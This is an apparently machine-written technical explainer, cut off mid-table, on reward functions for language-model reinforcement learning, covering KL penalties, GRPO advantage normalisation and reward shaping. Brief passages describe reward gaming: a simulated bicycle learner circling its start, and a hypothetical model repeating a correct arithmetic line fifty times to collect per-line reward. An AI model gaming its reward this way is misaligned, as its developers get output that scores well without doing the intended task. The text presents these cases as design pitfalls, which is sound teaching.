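# Reward functions for language model responses: how a reward on a prompt and a response is defined and specified

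## What a reward on a prompt and a response is

A reward function for a language model is a rule that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning mostly where grading a response is easier than writing a good one. For example, a person can often pick the better of two summaries without being able to write an ideal one, and a program can run tests on code without being able to write it.

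Much of the present formulation goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. OpenAI applied the method at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, and DeepSeek later used automatically checked answers to improve its R1 model's mathematical reasoning. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues observe that most parts of the training problem follow naturally from the way language models generate text. The exception is the reward function, which someone has to design and which determines what the model will learn.

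### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats until it samples a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

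The prompt x is everything the model receives before it writes: system instructions, earlier conversation and the current request. The response y is the full text the model writes for that prompt, up to the end-of-text token or the length limit. The reward function must return a number even for a response that the length limit cuts off mid-sentence.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" a model writes "40" with probability 0.625, follows it with "8" with probability 0.8, and then always stops. It answers "408" with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The policy, written π(y | x), is the model being trained, viewed as this distribution.

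### The reward function and the training goal

With X as the set of possible prompts and Y as the set of possible responses, a reward function is a map

r : X × Y → ℝ

that is, a rule giving a real number for every pair (x, y). The definition leaves the source of the number open. It could come from a short program, a person or another neural network. It also leaves open how much of the response matters. In *Knapsack RL* (2025), for example, a response consists of written reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct for x and 0 otherwise. Faulty reasoning that happens to arrive at 408 earns the full reward.

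Strictly, a function always returns the same number for the same prompt and response. A program that compares an answer with a key does this, but a language model asked for a grade may return 7 one time and 8 the next. In that case, r(x, y) is best read as the mean grade. The training algorithm in *RAPID* (2025) assumes a fixed reward for simplicity but works unchanged with a noisy one.

The training goal is to find a policy with a high average reward:

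J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from a dataset D and y drawn from π(· | x)

The objective is the average reward over many repetitions of drawing a prompt from the dataset and letting the policy write a response. Ziegler and colleagues wrote it this way in 2019. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) use the same expression, so the definition has been stable while models and algorithms have changed a great deal.

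### Why the reward needs the prompt

The response "408" should get a reward of 1 for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and 0 for "What is 17 × 25?", where the answer is 425. A function of the response alone would give "408" the same reward for both prompts.

However, the function does not have to parse the question. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, a reward function receives a batch of prompts, the responses to them and any other columns in the dataset, and returns a list with one number per response. The documentation's example of a correctness reward extracts the answer from the response and compares it with a reference answer stored alongside the prompt. It does not use the prompt's text, so the prompt affects the reward only through that stored answer. If someone shuffled the reference answers, the function would still run without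 an error, but it would reward the wrong responses.

Other rewards depend on the response alone. The same documentation includes one that counts tokens and one that checks a format. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the reward 1 − PERSPECTIVE(y), where the Perspective classifier scores the response y from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses the same formula. Wu, Hu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on prompts known to draw out offensive text, then sampled four responses per test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores fell from 0.192 to 0.130.

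Ignoring the prompt is reasonable for that purpose, since an insult is usually an insult whatever came before it. But it would be a poor choice as the only reward for a model that answers questions, because "408" gets the same reward for both multiplications, and so does any other harmless sentence with the same toxicity score. Whenever r depends only on y, a policy can maximise its average reward by giving one top-scoring response to every prompt. Wu and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point, which discourages this.

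A sentiment score depends on the prompt only if the classifier receives the prompt. Applied to the response alone, the score has the same limitation as the toxicity score. Ziegler and colleagues applied their classifier to the prompt and response joined together. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated 24 more, and a classifier built from Amazon reviews scored the combined text for positive sentiment. A reward needs the prompt as an input to measure relevance, but including it isn't sufficient. This reward didn't measure whether the continuation followed from the excerpt, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on a separate penalty to keep the text coherent.

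### One policy-gradient step on 17 × 24

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and suppose the policy has only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | 0.50 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.59 |
| "418" | 0.30 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.24 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.17 |

The average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer. If the dataset also contains "What is 17 × 25?", and the policy answers that correctly with probability 0.7, the average over the two prompts is 0.6. If the first prompt appears three times as often as the second, the average is 0.55. The goal therefore also depends on the choice of prompts, which r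 does not specify.

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so training estimates the average reward from samples. If five of eight sampled responses to the first prompt are "408", the estimate is 0.625.

The last two columns of the table come from a policy-gradient step, the kind of update behind most of the algorithms in this field. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this step as the product of a direction and a number. The direction is the change to the model's parameters that makes a sampled response more likely, and the number measures how good that response was. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative number moves them the opposite way.

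That number is usually the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the reward to expect for this prompt. The advantage measures how much better the response scored than expected. With a baseline of 0.5, "408" has an advantage of +0.5 and the other two responses have −0.5 each, so a sampled "418" becomes less likely. If the algorithm used the raw reward instead, a sampled "418" would contribute nothing, since its reward is 0. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise from working with a few samples. It leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and a push applied equally to every response cancels out. The baseline is often estimated as the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt.

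We can calculate the new probabilities for a toy policy that stores one adjustable score per response and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Averaged over samples, a step of size 1 changes each score by the response's probability times its advantage, which is +0.25 for "408", −0.15 for "418" and −0.10 for "I don't know". The new probabilities are about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. Real models don't store a separate score for each response. They use the same parameters for all prompts, so a step taken on 17 × 24 also changes the answers to 17 × 25, for better or worse.

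If the policy in this example never wrote "408", every sample would earn 0, every advantage would be 0, and training would not change the policy, whichever algorithm was used. Davis and Recht stress that the starting model must already succeed some of the time for training on its own correct answers to help.

The table gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same reward, which may not be what the designer wants. Suppose the reward for "I don't know" were 0.2 instead. The average reward would be 0.54, and "I don't know" would have an advantage of −0.34, against −0.54 for "418", so training would still discourage it. On a harder prompt, where the policy is right with probability 0.1, wrong with probability 0.7 and says it doesn't know with probability 0.2, the average is 0.14 and "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.06, so training with the same reward function would encourage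 it. Whether training encourages a response depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the policy's other responses to that prompt.

### How this differs from classical reinforcement learning

Lambert introduces classical reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat, which observes the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Two things change when the learner is a language model.

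In the classical setting, researchers treat the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the person building the learner cannot change. For a language model, the designer writes the reward or trains a model to supply it, and can revise it if the results are poor. Lambert says this gives the designer more flexibility and control but makes the implementation more complicated. A policy may therefore behave badly because it has correctly optimized a reward that was badly written.

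The other change is that, in single-turn training, the response does not affect the next prompt. Turning on the heater changes the temperature the thermostat will observe a minute later, but the training program draws the next prompt from the dataset regardless of how the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, so the average-reward goal above has no sum over time. Researchers call this setup a contextual bandit.

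Agents that work over several turns are the exception. In *SAPO* (2026), the policy issues a command, the environment carries it out, and the result shapes what the policy sees at the next turn. The reward often arrives only at the end. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that such agents usually observe only part of their environment's state. The designer has to decide whether r applies to one turn or the whole episode.

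A language model also begins reinforcement learning with abilities worth keeping, whereas the thermostat starts out acting at random. Many training runs therefore use a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is about 0.018 after the step in the table, and would be about 0.69 if the policy always answered "408". Some training objectives subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward.

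### What the designer has to decide

Five decisions turn the definition into something usable, and it helps to take them in this order.

1. The unit that receives a number. It can be the finished response or each step, sentence or token within it. Wu and colleagues tried both for toxicity, scoring the whole text in one run and the change after each sentence in another.
2. The source of the number. Yang and colleagues distinguish models trained on labelled comparisons, rules that a program can check, and language models prompted to act as graders. Arithmetic needs only a rule.
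3. The combination, if there is more than one reward. Hugging Face's trainer adds them up, with optional weights, so a designer who rewards both correctness and format has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other.
4. The scale. A correctness check returns 0 or 1, while the sentiment score of Ziegler and colleagues had no upper or lower bound. When they trained a reward model on human choices instead, they rescaled its output to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.
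5. The tests to run before training. For the arithmetic task, an obvious one is to submit "408" with both questions and confirm that the function returns 1 for 17 × 24 and 0 for 17 × 25.

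## Which features of the reward change the trained model

Two reward functions can lead to the same trained model even if they disagree on the score of every response. They are not guaranteed to lead to the same model just because they rank all responses in the same order. Working out the best policy for a given reward, when training also penalizes drift from the reference model, helps show which differences matter.

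### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many training runs maximise the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference model:

J_β(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β gives the reward more influence. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

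π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses.

The proof is short. By the definition of KL divergence, the objective for a single prompt is the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r turns the objective into

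β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) credits the formula to earlier work and uses it to train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

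In the earlier example of three responses to "What is 17 × 24?", the rewards stay the same and the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are now the reference model's. With β = 1, "408" has a weight of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, while the other two responses keep weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.86 gives "408" a probability of about 0.73. With β = 0.25, the multiplier for "408" is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and its probability is about 0.98. The two wrong responses keep their 3:2 ratio in both cases because they earn the same reward.

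With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), whatever those odds are. At β = 0.25, accuracy rises from 10% to about 86% on one prompt, but only from 0.1% to about 5% on a harder one. A β that suits easy prompts can therefore allow little improvement on hard ones.

Training may stop well short of the optimum given by the formula, so the trained model depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. In a test on film reviews with a known sentiment reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that their method reached a higher reward than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm) at every level of KL divergence, although both methods optimize the same objective.

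### Offset, scale and shape

The table applies the formula to several versions of the arithmetic reward.

| Rewards for "408", "418", "I don't know" | β | P("408") | P("418") | P("I don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 6, 5, 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
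| 1, 0, 0.447 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Adding 5 to every reward does not change the trained model. Neither does adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x, because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A bonus for short responses does not cancel, because it differs between responses to the same prompt.

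An offset can still make training noisier. Suppose a designer adds 100 to every reward and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. The update for a sampled "408" is then weighted by 101 and the update for a sampled "418" by 100, so the useful difference of 1 becomes clear only after averaging over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues note that leaving a prompt-only term in the reward can make learning unstable for this reason.

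Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 4, because the formula contains the two only as the ratio r/β. Readers therefore learn little from a reported value such as β = 0.05 unless they also know the scale of the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Under this scheme, doubling the reward should leave the trained model roughly unchanged, because β rises until the divergence returns to its target.

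The last two rows show the effect of shape. In the first, "I don't know" gets partial credit of 0.2. In the second, every reward is replaced by its square root, which leaves 0 and 1 alone but turns 0.2 into 0.447. The ranking of the three responses is unchanged, but "418" is more likely than "I don't know" at the optimum for the original rewards and less likely at the optimum for the square roots. A designer who grades responses from 0 to 10 is therefore deciding how much better a 9 is than an 8, as well as which response is better.

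A reward with only two values has no relative spacing to choose, since any transformation that keeps correct above incorrect only changes the offset and scale. Best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, uses only the ranking, so a reward that works well for it may still have scores that are badly spaced for training.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

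The prompt-only offset matters again when a reward model learns from people's choices between responses. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ))

If two responses score 1 and 0, the model of how people choose predicts that they pick the first about 73% of the time. It predicts the same for scores of 101 and 100, and 88% for scores of 2 and 0. If this model is right, comparisons can therefore determine the size of the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not the offset, a constant added to all of that prompt's scores. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how scores for 17 × 24 should line up with scores for a request to summarise an article.

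Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that one must either impose a normalising rule or read the scores only as comparisons. A trained reward model returns a number for every prompt, but a poor answer to one prompt may get 3.1 while an excellent answer to another gets 0.4. A rule such as "keep all responses that score above 2" may select certain prompts instead of good responses. A correctness check avoids this problem because 1 means "correct" for every prompt.

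Two rules for normalising rewards appear in the literature. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model using all prompts pooled together, which fixes one overall constant and leaves differences between prompts in place. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that set the mean reward to zero for each prompt separately. This removes the offset that depends only on the prompt, but a score of 0 then means an average response to that prompt, which may be good or bad.

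A trained policy doesn't reveal the offset either. At the optimum with β = 1, the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) is about 0.38 for "408" and −0.62 for "418". The difference of 1 equals the gap between the two rewards, but the rewards could have been 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends this equivalence to rewards on single tokens, where a wider family of changes, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

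### Group normalisation

Many current algorithms transform the reward before using it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes the advantage of response i as

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

For groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, this gives the following advantages.

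| Correct responses | Correct, divided | Incorrect, divided | Correct, undivided | Incorrect, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response gets 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65. Some programs compute the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which would give 2.47. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

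Subtracting the mean removes the rewards' offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of −1 and 1, or of 0 and 10. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 therefore has no effect if it is the only reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this discards information. In a group of two responses, rewards of 0 and 2 give the same advantages as 0 and 1, even when the 2 means that a response satisfied two requirements instead of one.

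The same arithmetic can amplify trivial differences. If a reward model gives seven responses 0.50 and the eighth 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. When the 0.01 is noise, the update pushes the policy strongly in an arbitrary direction. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage would be less than 0.01.

A group of responses whose rewards are all equal gives no signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of a correct response and G is the group size. For groups of eight, the probability is under 1% at p = 0.5 but about 43% at p = 0.1. For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.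 One remedy is DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

Discarding groups also biases the baseline. For a prompt with success rate p = 0.1, the groups of eight that remain have an average success rate of about 18%, so their mean is too high a baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this bias and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias but does not remove it.

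### The dispute over the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards vary little on very easy and very hard prompts, so the division gives those prompts extra weight, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group's mean reward. It also removes GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, because that division reduced the penalty on long wrong answers.

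Bay and Yearick calculated the size of the extra weight. When k of the G responses in a group are correct, the update moves the policy from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones with strength σ = √(k(G − k))/G, the group's standard deviation. Without the division by σ, the strength is σ². Evenly split prompts get the strongest push under both rules. With the division, a hard prompt with one correct response in eight gets a strength of 0.33, which is 66% of the 0.50 for an evenly split prompt. Without it, the hard prompt gets 0.11, which is 44% of the 0.25 for an evenly split one.

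Whether this counts as a bias depends on the goal. Davis and Recht show that, for large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05, so a gain of one percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much on a prompt with p = 0.05 as on one with p = 0.5. Both goals have the same ideal solution, a policy that is always correct. They can favour different policies when the model cannot improve on every prompt at once, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one goal.

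A designer who cares most about hard problems might want the extra weight. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. However, the simulation adjusted each prompt's success rate separately, so learning on one prompt could not help with another, whereas in a language model it would.

If the KL penalty stays outside the normalised reward, dividing r by σ also has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by σ for that prompt. With β = 1 and a raw reward of 0 or 1, a prompt with an initial success rate of 10% has a success rate of about 23% at the optimum. Dividing the reward by its initial standard deviation, 0.3, raises that to about 76%. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives that, when β is large and p is the initial success rate, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the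 optimum is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) for the raw reward and 1/(2β²) for the standardised one. With standardised rewards, the policy can therefore move about equally far from its starting point on every prompt.

In practice, the choice has made little difference to accuracy on mathematics:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter incorrect responses while maintaining reasoning performance. They removed both divisions together, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.
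- Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing, using an 8-billion-parameter model. All three performed similarly.
- *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, describes the same three options and finds no significant difference in either evaluation scores or the growth of response length.
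- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for two runs of Dr. GRPO with a 1-billion-parameter model, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The gap is about the size of the difference between random seeds, and the runs lasted only 80 steps.

The evidence against dividing is stronger when the outcome is uncertain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of chance events. With standard GRPO, they became extremely overconfident, while with PPO, or with GRPO without the division, they were well calibrated.

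For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance, two responses predict 0.90 and 0.99, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If the event occurs, 0.99 scores better by about 0.1. If it doesn't, 0.99 scores worse by about 2.3. On average, 0.90 earns the higher raw reward, because the rare large loss from predicting 0.99 outweighs the frequent small gains. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two gaps equal in size, so 0.99, which scores better 90% of the time, now has the higher average, and training pushes the policy towards it.

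For a reliable correctness check on arithmetic, dividing by the group's standard deviation and not dividing are both defensible. For graded scores, noisy reward models or predictions of chance events, not dividing looks like the safer default, because dividing removes the information in the size of a difference.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation controls the overall size of the updates without reweighting prompts against one another. But "batch normalisation" can refer to two procedures, which differ in the mean they subtract before dividing. The formula in *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, subtracts the mean of the whole batch. This leaves differences between prompts' average rewards in the advantages, so if a reward model scores every response to one prompt above the batch mean, even the worst gets a positive advantage. The other procedure avoids this by subtracting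 the mean reward of each prompt's own responses.

### Where to put the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty inside the reward. They trained the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

and the average of the second term over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence. Besides keeping the text coherent, the penalty encourages varied output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

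The combined reward R depends on the policy as well as on x and y, so it is not a reward function in the sense defined earlier. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, "408" has a combined reward of 1 and "418" has 0. At the optimum for β = 1, "408" has 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 and "418" has 0 + 0.62 = 0.62. "I don't know" also has 0.62, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy. Recording r and the penalty separately during a run shows whether a fall in R comes from worse responses or from more drift away from the reference model.

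Putting the penalty inside the reward also causes a problem with group normalisation. If all eight responses in a group are correct, r alone gives no signal, but their penalties will differ slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes those slight differences as large as the difference between right and wrong answers.

GRPO popularised the alternative, which normalises r alone and adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of this change. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. The estimator K1 is log(π/π_ref), and K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π). At the β = 1 optimum of the arithmetic example, K1 is 0.38 for "408" and −0.62 for each of the other two responses, while K3 is 0.06 and 0.24 respectively. Both average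 to the true divergence of 0.11, but K3 varies less.

An estimate of the divergence can be correct on average while its gradient is not. Changing the parameters affects the divergence by altering both how often the policy writes each response and the log-ratio of each response. Differentiating a loss term captures only the change in the log-ratios. For K1 that part averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and doesn't, on average, pull the policy towards the reference model. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with responses sampled from the current policy.

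| Estimator | Position | Gradient matches the KL penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward, the combination with the correct gradient, also led to better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. When the samples come from an older copy of the policy, as in many large systems, none of the four combinations has a correct gradient. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still help keep such training stable.

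GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. The gradient of K3 pulls the policy towards the reference model, but the optimum differs from the one the exponential formula gives. For the toy policy with one adjustable score per response, and advantages not divided by the standard deviation, training settles with the probability of "408" at about 0.71 for β = 1 and 0.89 for β = 0.25, while the formula gives 0.73 and 0.98. The formula is only a rough guide to what a given β will do in GRPO.

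The remaining option is to leave the penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, whereas a rule that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. This argument assumes that the rule has no loopholes, and it doesn't cover the penalty's other uses, such as keeping the reasoning readable. Without the penalty, if the reward checks only the final answer, a policy that always reaches 408 is optimal whether or not its reasoning is readable.

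### What published training runs do

Published runs from 2025 differ in whether they use a KL penalty and in how they normalise advantages. DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with the KL penalty in the loss. Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax's M1 had no KL term, and Khatri and colleagues followed them in their ScaleRL recipe. They ran ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. Magistral normalises advantages across the prompts in each minibatch, and ScaleRL across those in each batch. Khatri and colleagues chose batch-level normalisation because it was theoretically sound and marginally better. ScaleRL also filters out groups whose rewards are all equal. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 follows Dr. GRPO in subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

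Papers from 2026 still differ on the normalisation rule. *GDPO* divides each reward separately by its standard deviation within the group, then normalises over the batch. The October 2026 experiments in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* still treat division by the group's standard deviation as the standard method. The same reward function can therefore train different models in two of these systems, so a specification of r is incomplete without the normalisation rule, β and the position of the penalty.

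## Rewarding the whole response, each step or each token

A reward r(x, y) is one number for a finished response, but the policy writes the response one token at a time, and training changes the probability of each token. Researchers treat either the whole response as a single decision or each token as a separate decision. Both approaches lead to the same training update in the simplest case, but the updates differ once a designer discounts later rewards, adds rewards partway through a response or trains on conversations with several turns.

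### The bandit and the token-level decision process

The contextual bandit treats the whole response as one action with one reward. The alternative is a token-level Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model for decisions made in sequence. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the software appends the chosen token to the text.

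| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | The whole response | The next token |
| After an action | The episode ends | The token joins the text |
| Reward | r(x, y), once | One number per token |

With GPT-2's vocabulary and responses of exactly 24 tokens, the bandit has more than 10¹¹² possible actions, while the MDP has 50,257 at each of 24 steps.

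The MDP needs a reward for every token, and most designers have only r(x, y). The usual solution for a response of T tokens is to put the whole reward on the last one:

r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = r(x, y)

The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so without discounting, every token has the same return, r(x, y). The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so weighting each token's term by r(x, y) is the same as weighting the whole sum by it. With the same baseline, the bandit and the MDP therefore give the same policy-gradient update.

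The MDP formulation changes the training as well as the notation when the algorithm estimates a separate baseline for each partial response, as PPO does with a second network called a critic. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues point out that this creates a mismatch, because developers train the reward model as if for a bandit but then optimize its score token by token.

The model starts its answer to 17 × 24 with "40" with probability 0.625 and then continues with "8" with probability 0.8. Its chance of a correct answer is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after "40" and 1 after "8". A perfect critic would credit each token with the change in that chance, so "40" would get +0.3 and "8" would get +0.2. If the model wrote "409" instead, "40" would still get +0.3 and "9" would get −0.8.

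GRPO has no critic, so the tokens "40" and "9" in "409" get the same negative advantage, which is −0.5 with a baseline of 0.5. But four in five responses that begin with "40" are correct, so the average advantage of "40" over all of them is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the critic's figure. A whole-response reward gives each token the right credit on average, but with noise that generally grows with the length of the response.

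### What discounting does

Classical reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Rafailov and colleagues note that training on human feedback typically omits this discounting. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 1 because a response has a finite length.

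With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on the last of 500 tokens, the first token's return is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7% of the reward. Only the last 69 tokens or so have a return above one half. The opening of the response, where the model may choose its method, would get almost no learning signal.

Discounting also changes which response is best. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the last token, a correct answer is worth 0.37 at the first token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.007 if it is 500 tokens long. Discounting therefore implicitly rewards brevity in correct answers. If wrong answers earn −1, a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short one. A designer who wants short responses should put that preference in r, where others can see and adjust it.

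### Extra rewards that cancel

A reward given only at the end of a long response provides little guidance. Smaller rewards along the way can provide more, but they can also encourage unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm from 1998. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Similarly, a language model that receives 0.1 for every correct line of arithmetic could increase its reward by writing "17 × 20 = 340" fifty times.

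Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to every state. When the policy moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

or just Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without discounting. A bicycle that returns to where it was has gained nothing overall. Ng and colleagues proved that such additions never change the best policy. They also proved that any other addition might change it, unless one knows more about the particular problem.

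The proof for a single response is a matter of adding up. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum of all the rewards is

r(x, y) + Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

If every finished response has zero potential, the total reward is r(x, y) minus an offset that depends only on the prompt, so the best policy is unchanged.

Suppose the model answers 17 × 24 with four tokens, and let Φ be its current chance of ending with the correct answer.

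| Token | Φ before | Φ after | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
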